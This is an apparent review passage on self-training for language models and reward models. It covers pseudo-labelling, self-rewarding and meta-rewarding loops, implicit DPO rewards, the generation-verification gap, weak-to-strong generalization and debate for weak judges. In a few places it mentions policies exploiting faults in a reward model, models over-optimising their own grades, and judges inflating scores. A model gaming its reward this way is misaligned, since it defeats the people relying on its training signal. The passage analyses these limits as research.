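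The table gives each reward model's accuracy in picking the better response. RewardBench is a public test of 2,985 such choices. The last four rows show results for Huang and colleagues' method, averaged over three language models.

| Model or dataset | Share of labels used | Those labels only | After self-training | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 25% | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
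| Llama 3 8B, RewardBench | 6.25% | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| Assistant conversations | 15% | 57.5% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| Summaries | 15% | 59.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 63.5% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| Stack Overflow answers | 15% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 69.4% |

For Llama 3 8B, self-training closed 88 per cent of the gap between training on a sixteenth of the labels and training on all of them. Huang and colleagues' method gained 7.9 points on average. It beat training on every label in five of their twelve combinations of model and dataset, though usually by less than a point.

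The gains shrink quickly. Gemma improved by only 0.3 points in its third round, when the share of pseudo-labels in its training data had stopped growing. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the first round added 4.5 points on average. The second added the least because it supplied more of the same easy pairs. It even made Llama 2 13B worse on UltraFeedback. The third round added more, when the rule switched to harder pairs. Huang and colleagues prove that accuracy never falls if the first model is better than chance and its confident labels are reliable enough. The drop on UltraFeedback suggests these conditions do not always hold.

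He and colleagues also tried their method on PairRM, a small reward model already trained on preferences, and gave it no further labels. Its overall score on RewardBench rose from 58.0 to 70.1 per cent, mostly because accuracy on safety questions rose from 39.8 to 88.9 per cent. Accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 53.3 to 43.0 per cent, which is worse than guessing. He and colleagues attribute such drops to answer length. The better answer in the benchmark tends to be longer for ordinary chat questions and shorter for difficult ones, so a small model that improves on one kind can get worse on the other. A confidence threshold does not prevent this, since a model can be very confident that longer answers are better.

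The models also had more outside help than these percentages reflect. The unlabelled pairs came from the same curated datasets as the labelled ones, so the experiments did not test whether a model can label unfamiliar kinds of text. Both groups used UltraFeedback, whose labels came from a stronger language model rather than from people.

### One model that writes and grades

In these language experiments, only the labels changed from round to round, not the responses. *Self-rewarding* loops replace the responses too. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) contrasts these loops, in which the policy and its reward change together, with ordinary pseudo-labelling, in which labels pass only from teacher to student.

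The best-known example is Yuan, Pang and colleagues' *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They started with Llama 2 70B, a language model not yet trained to follow instructions, and two sets of seed data. The first contained 3,200 prompts with good human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The second contained 1,630 examples of grading.

Open Assistant contains human rankings of several answers to a prompt but no explanations of the rankings, so Yuan and colleagues generated the grading examples with a model trained on the 3,200 answers. The model wrote a short justification and a score out of 5 for each ranked answer. They kept these evaluations only when the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking.

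After training on both sets, the model goes through the following loop.

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat, writes new prompts modelled on eight examples.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every answer three times and averages the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the resulting model begins the next round.

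If the four answers have average scores of 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 and 3.0, the first and last form the pair and the middle two go unused. The loop produced 3,964 pairs in its first pass and 6,942 in its second. Adding only the best answers to the training data, without the worst ones for comparison, did not help.

### What the loop improved

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate rose from 9.9 to 15.4 and then 20.4 per cent. Yuan and colleagues count these as three iterations, but the first model was trained only on seed data, so the loop ran twice. In direct comparisons, also graded by GPT-4, the final model beat the previous one on 47.7 per cent of prompts and lost on 12.5 per cent. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer,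 and found that each iteration did better than the last against a baseline.

The answers also grew much longer, from an average of 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the higher win rates. Their own comparison does not rule this out, because people can favour long answers too.

The model also became a better judge, though mostly before the loop began. After training on the 3,200 answers alone, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1 per cent of held-out pairs. Adding the grading examples raised this to 78.7 per cent. The two passes of the loop then raised it to 80.4 and 81.7 per cent, though they contained no further examples of grading. Human rankings, through the grading examples, account for 13.6 points of the improvement and the loop for 3. The wording of the grading instructions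 had a larger effect than either. With a different five-point scale, the model trained on the 3,200 answers agreed with people only 26.6 per cent of the time.

On AlpacaEval, the loop did not improve mathematics or logical reasoning. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10, the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose slightly, from 3.83 to 4.17, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, accuracy fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows, and note that the seed prompts contained little reasoning. The grading is another likely cause, since a model that cannot solve a problem often cannot tell which of its four attempts is correct.

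The training also relied on other models more than the name "self-rewarding" suggests. Llama 2-Chat wrote the prompts in the main experiments, and GPT-4 graded nearly all the results. Anthropic's Claude 2 determined when each round of training stopped. Every 200 steps, it compared the model's current answers to 253 prompts with its answers at the previous check. These comparisons could catch a model that got worse late in a round by over-optimising its own grades. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the loop would have worked without an outside judge.

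### Training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues' loop trains the model to write better answers but doesn't directly train it to grade them, so any improvement in its grading is a side effect. If the answers improve and the grading doesn't, the grades will eventually stop distinguishing better answers from worse ones. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the *meta-judge*, in which the same model compares two of its own evaluations of an answer and picks the more accurate one.

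In each round, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and evaluates each answer eleven times. For each prompt, the method selects the answer whose scores vary the most. The meta-judge compares the evaluations of that answer two at a time, in both orders because it may favour whichever comes first. These comparisons give each evaluation an Elo score, and the highest- and lowest-scoring evaluations form a preference pair. DPO trains the model on these pairs and the usual pairs of answers.

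The method also deals with length by treating answers with similar scores as equally good and choosing among them by length, rather than simply taking the best and worst answers. Suppose the scores for one prompt range from 2.5 to 4.5 and the setting ρ is 0.4. The method uses the shortest answer scoring at least 3.7 as the preferred one and the longest answer scoring at most 3.3 as the rejected one.

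Four rounds of training with the meta-judge raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent, after a statistical correction for answer length. The answers stayed at about 2,000 characters. A version of Yuan and colleagues' loop with the same length rule but no meta-judge reached 35.5 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on the meta-judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, the final scores were 29.1 per cent with the meta-judge and 27.3 per cent without it, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. The simpler loop had been slightly ahead a round earlier.

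The evidence that the judge improved is weak. On 170 pairs of answers, its agreement with GPT-4 was 57.4 per cent after four rounds, compared with 53.0 per cent for the simpler loop and 56.0 per cent for the original model. With so few pairs, differences of this size could be due to chance. On a second test the two loops scored almost the same, at 64.5 and 64.4 per cent. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the rise did not last.

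The meta-judge deteriorated quickly. When two evaluations gave different scores, it chose the higher one 63 per cent of the time at first and 98 per cent after one round of training. As a result, the judge learned to give higher scores. Its average rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones, so the experiment trained the judge only in the first two rounds. The meta-judge had the same problem as the judge it was meant to improve, because nothing outside the model checked its choices.

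### Using the reward inside DPO

When a model is prompted to grade answers out of 5, the scores are too coarse to separate answers of similar quality, and a small model may not follow the grading instructions well. A model trained with DPO already provides a finer score, its implicit reward.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use this score to rank 16 answers to each prompt. Their method, DICE, takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair, runs DPO again and repeats. The score of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

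$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha |y|,$$

where π_new is the current model, π_old is the model before its last round of training, and |*y*| is the answer's length in characters.

The last term, a length penalty, corrects a strong bias towards longer answers. Without it, the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. DICE searches for the value of α that brings this difference closest to zero, and α = 0.023 reduced it to −21. In the first round with Zephyr 7B, which had already gone through DPO, training only on generated pairs gave a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 13.3 per cent without the penalty and 18.9 per cent with it. Doubling the penalty cut the average answer to 876 characters and the win rate to 14.4 per cent. Like D-REX's assumption about noise, the penalty adds a belief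 of the designer's, here that better answers should not be longer on average.

Under the formula, an answer scores well if the last round of training made it more probable, so the next round tends to push the model further in the same direction. To counteract this, Chen and colleagues mix in some of the preference pairs from the original DPO training. For Zephyr, an equal mix of old and new pairs worked best over two rounds. In the first round alone, however, the old pairs added only 0.2 points once the length penalty was in place.

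After two rounds, Zephyr's win rate had risen from 12.7 to 20.7 per cent, and a Llama 3 8B model's from 18.2 to 27.6 per cent. The same models reached only 14.1 and 21.8 per cent when they were prompted to grade their own answers, but unlike Yuan and colleagues' model, they had not been specifically trained to grade. The implicit reward also agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8 per cent of 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, compared with 62.4 per cent for a separate reward model trained on the same data.

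These results are somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues chose β, which sets the strength of training, by performance on AlpacaEval 2 itself. They did the same for the methods they compared with DICE, so the comparison is more reliable than the absolute scores. They found no further improvement after three rounds.

*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) also applies the implicit reward to existing preference pairs. It keeps the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected answers, and adds new pairs of the model's own answers chosen by the same rule. A small difference may mean that the label is doubtful or reflects something irrelevant, such as length. Of four ways of selecting pairs, this one produced the model whose implicit rewards depended least on length. The rule is the same as SURF's confidence rule, except that it uses the language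 model instead of a separate reward model.

### Requiring verdicts to agree

A model can judge the same pair differently each time, so training on a single verdict also teaches it this randomness. *ConsistRM* (2026) has a reward model judge each pair several times, then combines these verdicts with the pair's labels from earlier rounds to form a new pseudo-label. Training rewards each verdict that matches the pseudo-label.

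Training a judge to agree with its own past verdicts should remove inconsistent errors, but it cannot remove consistent ones. A judge that always prefers the longer answer already agrees perfectly with its past verdicts, so training will reward that preference.

### Updating the reward model with the policy

A policy can also drift away from the answers that a fixed reward model learned from. To prevent this, *Mutual-Taught* (2025) updates the two in turn. The policy first trains on the reward model's scores. The reward model then trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the policy before its update and one from after it, with the later answer labelled as better. T-REX likewise treated later recordings as better when it ranked them by date. But if the policy has started to exploit a fault in the reward, the new labels will train the reward model to reward the exploit.

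Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, give the reward model a second output, the *value anchor*, which predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a given prompt. Their method, SAVE, compares new answers with this anchor rather than with old answers. The policy writes 16 answers to the prompt, and SAVE labels those that score above the anchor as good and those below it as bad. The reward model then trains to move the two groups' scores further apart, the anchor adjusts to the new average, and the policy trains on the updated scores.

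SAVE also ignores answers that score too close to the anchor. At the start of training, an answer must score at least 1.1 points above or below the anchor. This required distance shrinks to zero by the middle of training.

Wang and colleagues use an example to show why they don't follow Yuan and colleagues in pairing the best answer with the worst. Asked for the topic of a passage, the policy answered "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which mean the same thing but scored 7.47 and 7.72. Pairing them would teach the reward model to prefer one phrase for no good reason. SAVE counted both as good because they scored above the anchor, which was at 5.38.

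The reward model had already trained on a large set of preferences, and SAVE raised its average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3 per cent. Pairing the best and worst answers gave 76.1 per cent, and further training on existing preference data gave 76.4. When Wang and colleagues froze the policy, so that only the reward model changed, accuracy was 76.5 per cent. They take this as evidence that a changing policy supplies more useful examples. However, nearly two thirds of the difference comes from a single benchmark, and replacing the reinforcement learning algorithm with another also lowered the average to 76.5.

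A small change to the labelling rule lowered accuracy by far more than SAVE had raised it. When Wang and colleagues replaced the learned anchor with the plain average of the 16 scores, accuracy fell to 68.6 per cent, which shows that a reward model trained on its own labels can lose in one run much of what it learned from people.

More encouragingly, the improved reward model passed the kind of test that McKinney and colleagues recommend, which is to train a new policy on it from scratch. After correction for length, the new policy won 54.2 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7 per cent for a policy trained on the original reward model and 53.3 per cent for the policy that had trained alongside SAVE.

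Wang and colleagues argue that the policy helps by finding answers that the reward model scores wrongly. But finding such an answer does not correct its score. An overrated answer lies above the anchor, so SAVE labels it as good and its score may rise further. SAVE can make the reward model more confident about the policy's current answers, but it has no information about which confident scores are wrong.

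### What each design keeps fixed

The designs differ in how long they use the original labels. He et al. put them back into the training data in every round, and DICE replays some of them. Yuan et al. use human judgments directly only before the first round.

| Design | Stays fixed | Changes during the loop |
|---|---|---|
| SURF | Confidence threshold, labels already given | Policy, reward model, stored behaviour, new teacher labels |
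| Semi-supervised reward modelling | Original labels, all responses, confidence threshold | Reward model, pseudo-labels |
| Self-Evolved Reward Learning | Original labels, all responses | Reward model, pseudo-labels, confidence rule |
| Self-Rewarding | Seed data, grading instructions, prompt writer, Claude 2 as stopping judge | One model as writer and judge, its answers and grades |
| Meta-Rewarding | Set of prompts, grading instructions, length rule | One model as writer, judge and meta-judge |
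| DICE | Set of prompts, original preference pairs | Policy, implicit reward, length penalty |
| ConsistRM | Rule for combining verdicts | Reward model, list of past labels |
| Mutual-Taught | Rule that later answers are better | Policy and reward model, in turn |
| SAVE | Set of prompts, filtering schedule | Policy, reward model, value anchor |

The original labels apply to the original responses, so replaying them helps a model retain what it learned but can't reveal new faults in its latest answers. Only two of these loops had an outside judge look at new behaviour during training. SURF used its scripted teacher, and Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2.

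## Estimating how much a self-training loop can gain

A self-training loop without an outside judge can improve a model only to the extent that its own grader can identify better answers. A developer can estimate the gain before training from how often the model answers correctly and how often its grader ranks a right answer above a wrong one.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.6 and writes two independent answers to it. Both are right 36 per cent of the time and both are wrong 16 per cent of the time. In the other 48 per cent of cases, one is right and the other is wrong. If the grader picks the right one in 75 per cent of these mixed pairs, the selected answer is right with probability

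$$0.36 + 0.48 \times 0.75 = 0.72.$$

A grader that picks the right one only half the time leaves the probability at 0.60. In general, if the model is right with probability *p* and the grader picks the right answer from a mixed pair with probability *q*, selection adds

$$2p(1-p)\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The gain is small for a model that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because it rarely produces mixed pairs. At *p* = 0.99, the same grader adds only half a percentage point.

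If training teaches the model to give the selected answers, it starts the next round at 72 per cent. A grader that stayed 75 per cent accurate on mixed pairs would eventually take the model to 100 per cent, but graders tend to make mistakes on the same questions each time. Suppose the grader is always right on one half of the question set and guesses on the other, which averages to 75 per cent. The first round still reaches 72 per cent, and the next two reach 79 and 80. The model then stops improving, because its accuracy on the second half stays at 60 per cent.

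A loop can also replace the grader with a vote by sampling many answers to each question and training the model on the most common one. Suppose a model answers each of 70 questions correctly 70 per cent of the time and each of another 30 correctly 30 per cent of the time, and gives the same wrong answer whenever it misses a question. Its accuracy starts at 58 per cent. If it converges fully on the majority answer, it gets the 70 questions right every time and the 30 wrong every time, so its accuracy stops at 70 per cent. The chance that eight attempts at one of the 30 harder questions include a right answer falls from 94 per cent to zero.

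### The generation-verification gap

The gain from selection measures the *generation-verification gap*, which is how much better a model is at recognising good outputs than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for any generator *f* and verifier *g*. If *J*(*f*) is the average quality of the generator's answers, and *f*_g is the generator after the verifier has filtered or reweighted them, then

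$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f_g) - J(f).$$

In self-training, the generator and verifier are the same model. The two-answer example has a gap of 12 percentage points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. In the example, the relative gap is 12 points out of a possible 40, or 30 per cent.

Comparing a model's accuracy before and after training can overstate self-improvement. In the first round of one experiment, two models improved by more than their gap because training also taught them to write answers in the format the scoring program expected.

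To measure the gap on mathematics problems, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and had the same model verify each answer once. With nearly every verification method, the smallest models had no gap, even though they could solve some of the problems. With a reliable method, the relative gap grew with pre-training compute. When one model generated the answers and another verified them, a stronger verifier widened the gap, while a stronger generator narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to detect.

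A task that is easy to check in theory may still be hard for a model to check. On small Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2 was right 8.8 per cent of the time, and filtering its answers added 17 points. Versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pre-training data includes examples of checking mathematical solutions but not Sudoku solutions.

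The gap also closes quickly. On school mathematics problems, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. As in the voting example, the models' answers became less varied. The models became more likely to produce at least one right answer in a few attempts, but less likely to produce at least one in many attempts.

The 72-billion-parameter model's gap was 2.1 to 2.5 points with any one of three verification methods, and rose to 3.65 points when an answer had to pass all three. A developer can run this kind of test before any training, using a few hundred questions with known answers. The test measures the model's accuracy on a single attempt, its accuracy after selection, and the share of questions with at least one correct sampled answer, which is the upper limit on accuracy after selection.

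### Recognising facts

On trivia, Song and colleagues found a gap of less than one point, even for a model that answered only 41 per cent of the questions correctly. They reasoned that a model has either learned a fact or has not, so checking an answer adds little.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. Larger commercial models showed a similar pattern on share prices and basketball scores.

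The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Davidson and colleagues mostly gave the model a candidate answer to check, as a user might. A self-training loop has to find the right answer among the model's own attempts, so it can't use the model's ability to recognise a right answer that the model never produces. Verification can also be out of date. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed fact, the models produced only the new answer but still accepted the old one as well.

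### Sharpening

A model that trains only on its own output receives no new information about the world. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that it can still improve if it contains knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. They define *sharpening* as any process that moves a model towards the responses it rates most highly itself:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x).$$

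The self-reward could be a judge's score, but their theorems use the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole response. The most probable response can be hard to find. Suppose a model starts with word A 60 per cent of the time and word B 40 per cent of the time. After A, it chooses evenly between two endings, and after B it always uses the same ending. Picking the most probable word at each step gives a response with a probability of 0.3, but the response that starts with B has a probability of 0.4.

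The cost of sharpening depends on how often the model already gives its favourite response *y*\*(*x*). Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right].$$

If the favourite appears once in 50 samples on every prompt, *C* is 50. In the hardest cases, any method that only samples responses and computes their probabilities provably needs a number of samples at least proportional to *C*. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes avoid this requirement.

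These theorems cover how to reach the model's most probable response, but not whether that response is right. The evidence that it tends to be right comes from experiments across seven models and six tasks, in which choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses often beat choosing the most probable word at each step. In the voting example, however, sharpening by probability would reach the same 70 per cent ceiling as the majority vote, because the model's most probable answer is wrong on 30 of the 100 questions.

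### A guarantee for self-rewarding, and what it covers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends this analysis to repeated rounds, again with the model's log-probability as the reward. Its main theorem bounds how often the final model π_T, after *T* rounds with *n* pairs each, gives its own favourite response *y*\*_T a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

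$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\bigl(1+\sqrt{cn}\bigr)^{(1-T)/2}.$$

Here κ₀ is the starting model's coverage coefficient, and γ measures how far the favourite response leads the runner-up. The constant *c* is the lowest probability that any model in the run gives to its favourite response on any prompt. The term *B*_T contains κ₀ and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The paper presents this as the reason self-rewarding can overcome a poor start.

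Extra rounds can reduce the bound by at most half. Because *c* is defined to cover the starting model as well as the later ones, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/*c*. The term that shrinks with more rounds is therefore never larger than the term that remains.

The theorem also does not guarantee correct answers, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time satisfies it perfectly. With log-probability as the reward, the ideal update raises every response's probability to a power above 1 and rescales the results. If three answers start at 60, 30 and 10 per cent and the power is 2, they move to 78, 20 and 2 per cent. The order never changes, and if the second answer is the right one, it becomes rarer each round.

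The judge in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding experiments reads each answer and scores it out of 5, so it can prefer an answer that the model seldom gives. Training could then make the second answer the most common if the judge is good, or promote the third if it is bad, and the guarantee covers neither case. The paper notes that its bound fits the early gains and later plateau in self-rewarding experiments, but the same pattern would appear if the judge could no longer tell the answers in any pair apart.

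### A curve that levels off

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe how the gap closes during training. They measure capability by uncertainty, the negative log-probability that a model gives to a response, so lower values are better. The solver's uncertainty *U*_s is for a single sampled response. The verifier's uncertainty *U*_v is for the response the model selects from several, by discarding those it scores poorly and taking the most probable of the rest, adjusted for length. Both fall at a rate that depends on the gap between them:

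$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx k(U_s - U_v) - b.$$

Here α, β, *k* and *b* are constants, and α is larger than β because the solver improves faster. The solution approaches a limit exponentially:

$$U_s(t) = U_{s,\infty} + \frac{\alpha\delta}{\alpha-\beta}\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}, \qquad U_{s,\infty} = U_{s,0} - \frac{\alpha\delta}{\alpha-\beta},$$

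where δ is the starting gap minus *b*/*k*. Suppose the solver starts at 100 and the verifier at 80, with α = 3, β = 1, *k* = 0.1 and *b* = 0. The solver's limit is then 100 − 30 = 70, and the remaining distance halves about every three and a half passes through the data. If the verifier didn't improve at all, β would be 0 and the solver would stop at 80, the level where the verifier started.

Exponential curves fit ten passes of training on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with an R² above 0.9. Sun and colleagues suggest fitting the curve to the first few passes to decide how long to train. However, an exponential would fit many processes that level off smoothly about as well, and a good fit to a completed run does not show that the first few passes would have predicted the limit.

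Falling uncertainty alone is not evidence of better answers, because the training directly minimises *U*_v and would also make the model more confident in wrong selections. In these experiments, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the training problems did rise, from 30 to 45 per cent on MATH's competition problems and from 73 to 89 per cent on GSM8K's school problems.

Sun and colleagues then replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On MATH, this added 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama 3.2 3B. On GSM8K, Phi-4-mini gained 0.1 points and Llama 3.2 3B lost 0.8. DeepSeek-V3 solved 91 per cent of the GSM8K problems, only slightly more than the self-trained models, so it could correct few of their errors. Whether its answers were added early, late or evenly throughout training made little difference.

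### The distance to an answer key

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much gain a self-training loop misses by training the same model with and without an answer key. The model had to work out which people in a puzzle always lie and which always tell the truth. It wrote several solutions, judged each one repeatedly, and trained with DPO on pairs in which it had accepted one solution and rejected the other. For comparison, they also trained the model with an answer key as the judge. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with two to eight people, and separately on the hardest of these. "Easy" puzzles have two or three people and "harder" ones have four or five.

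| Training | All puzzles | Six to eight people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| Self-verified, easy puzzles | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Self-verified, with revised solutions | 42.2% | 17.1% |
| Self-verified, three rounds | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| Self-verified, easy then harder puzzles | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| Answer key, easy puzzles | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| Answer key on easy puzzles, self-verified on harder | 48.0% | 22.9% |
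| Self-verified on easy puzzles, answer key on harder | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Answer key, easy then harder puzzles | 53.3% | 28.2% |

The best self-verified model scored 8.5 points below the best model trained with the key, and did worse than a model that had used the key only on easy puzzles. The self-verified results are also slightly inflated, because most use whichever voting threshold worked best. Self-verification on the easy puzzles prepared a model for later training with the key just as well as using the key on them did. On the harder puzzles it was a poor substitute, adding only 1.4 points to what the key had already achieved.

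The answer key tells the model which of its own solutions are right, which it doesn't otherwise know, but doesn't show it a better solution. Self-verification can only draw out ability the model already has. Qi and colleagues found that self-training raised accuracy on a single attempt but hardly changed the chance of at least one right answer in 32 attempts. The model became more reliable on puzzles it could already sometimes solve, but learned to solve few new ones.

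The gap between self-training and training with the answer key depends on the size of the model. Gemma 3 12B rose from 47.5 to 52.8 per cent when it revised its rejected solutions and trained on the improvements, and to 53.6 with the key. That comparison used only one round of the key on easy puzzles, and the smaller model had gained much more from a further stage. A 1-billion-parameter model improved only from 7.8 to 8.4 per cent by self-verification, and to 12.5 with the key. All three models are small by current standards, so the size of the gap may be different for the strongest models.

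When Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on a broader set of reasoning problems, including proofs, it gained 1.6 points on a sample of MATH and did not improve on GSM8K. They suggest that the model could not reliably distinguish a sound argument from one that only looked plausible.

### Students of a weaker teacher

Labels from a different, weaker model can also train a stronger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this as a model of humans supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. To measure the result, they defined the *performance gap recovered* as

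$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the larger model's performance when it trains on true labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, a GPT-4-level model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial share of the gap. In reward modelling, where the labels were preferences between ChatGPT responses, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of it. This is the most relevant result for self-training on preferences, and it suggests that success on questions with definite answers may not carry over to judgments of quality.

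Researchers disagree about why a student exceeds its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) reviews several explanations. The student may represent the problem better than the teacher, training may penalise complicated solutions more heavily, or training may stop before the student learns the teacher's errors.

Another explanation relates the gain to how much student and teacher disagree. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the teacher by at least the size of their disagreement. A developer could measure this disagreement without any true labels. The assumptions matter because a student can also disagree with its teacher by making new mistakes. According to the same paper, a student trained too long on weak labels will overfit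 to them.

Zeinalpour and Najafi show that a student needs none of these advantages. In their linear model, teacher and student have the same capacity and the same training rule, and both train to completion. The student still outperforms the teacher if the number of teacher-labelled examples is in the right range. With too few, the student learns too little. With too many, it reproduces the teacher's errors, so adding labels can make it worse. They cite experiments with language models in which adding teacher-labelled examples beyond some point also removed the student's advantage.

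A student trained only on its teacher's labels cannot make up for everything the teacher missed. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyse simple networks that learn different components of a target at different speeds. The teacher has limited capacity, and the student has unlimited capacity but is trained only on the teacher's predictions. Early in training, the student learns the components the teacher learned well. Later it learns the teacher's errors, and if training never stops, it becomes identical to the teacher.

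With the target scaled so that a model that has learned nothing has an error of 1, the student's error is at least the square of the teacher's:

$$L_{\text{student}} \ge L_{\text{teacher}}^2.$$

A teacher with an error of 0.1 can therefore produce a student with an error of 0.01 at best. If the teacher has learned nothing, the student can't learn anything either. The same holds for each component of the target, so one that the teacher missed entirely stays in the student's error however long the student trains. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the teacher's error is small but consists mostly of a component beyond the teacher's capacity, so the student can't improve on the teacher by more than a constant factor, whenever training stops.

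The result covers one simple kind of network, and its approximations of the networks' errors are not fully proven. The student also starts from zero, whereas a pre-trained language model may already know things that its weak teacher does not. Weak labels can then indicate which of its existing abilities to use. If part of the goal, such as how gently a robot should handle a cup, is missing from both the labels and the pre-training, the student cannot learn it.

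### Training a better verifier

If verification limits the gain, a developer can train the verifier. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) use the fact that a model finds mistakes more easily when it can compare an attempt with a correct solution. They show a model the attempt and the solution and have it write feedback. They then train the same model to give similar feedback without seeing the solution, and also reward it for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

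To test the verifier, Qwen3-8B wrote a solution, read the feedback and revised, for up to 20 rounds. On science problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in every preliminary attempt, its accuracy was 1.5 per cent without a verifier, 2.1 per cent with an untrained one and 21.0 per cent with the trained one. A model about 30 times larger scored 8.0 per cent without a verifier.

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the solver inside this loop, starting from a version that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key. Its first-attempt accuracy on hard mathematics problems, before any feedback, rose from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent, while further ordinary training produced no gain.

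The trained verifier accounts for only part of this improvement. Averaged over hard and very hard problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7 to 31.2 per cent with the trained verifier, and to 29.8 per cent when the solver used its own untrained feedback. Most of the gain therefore came from practice at revising. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3 per cent with it and 39.4 per cent without.

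The method is called "self-trained", but it uses outside information. The verifier learns from reference solutions, and the solver's reward comes from an answer key. The method shows how to make more use of known answers, but it does not overcome the limits of a loop without them.

### Adding a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) leave the models unchanged and give a weak judge more arguments to consider. A stronger model proposes an answer and argues for it, and a critic based on the same model agrees or disagrees. The judge then decides whether the answer is right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argues alone.

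They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and scored the judge by macro-F1, which weights its performance on right and wrong answers equally. Adding a critic improved the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the pairs. The other two pairs' scores changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, and neither change was statistically significant.

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gives most of the benefit with less computation.

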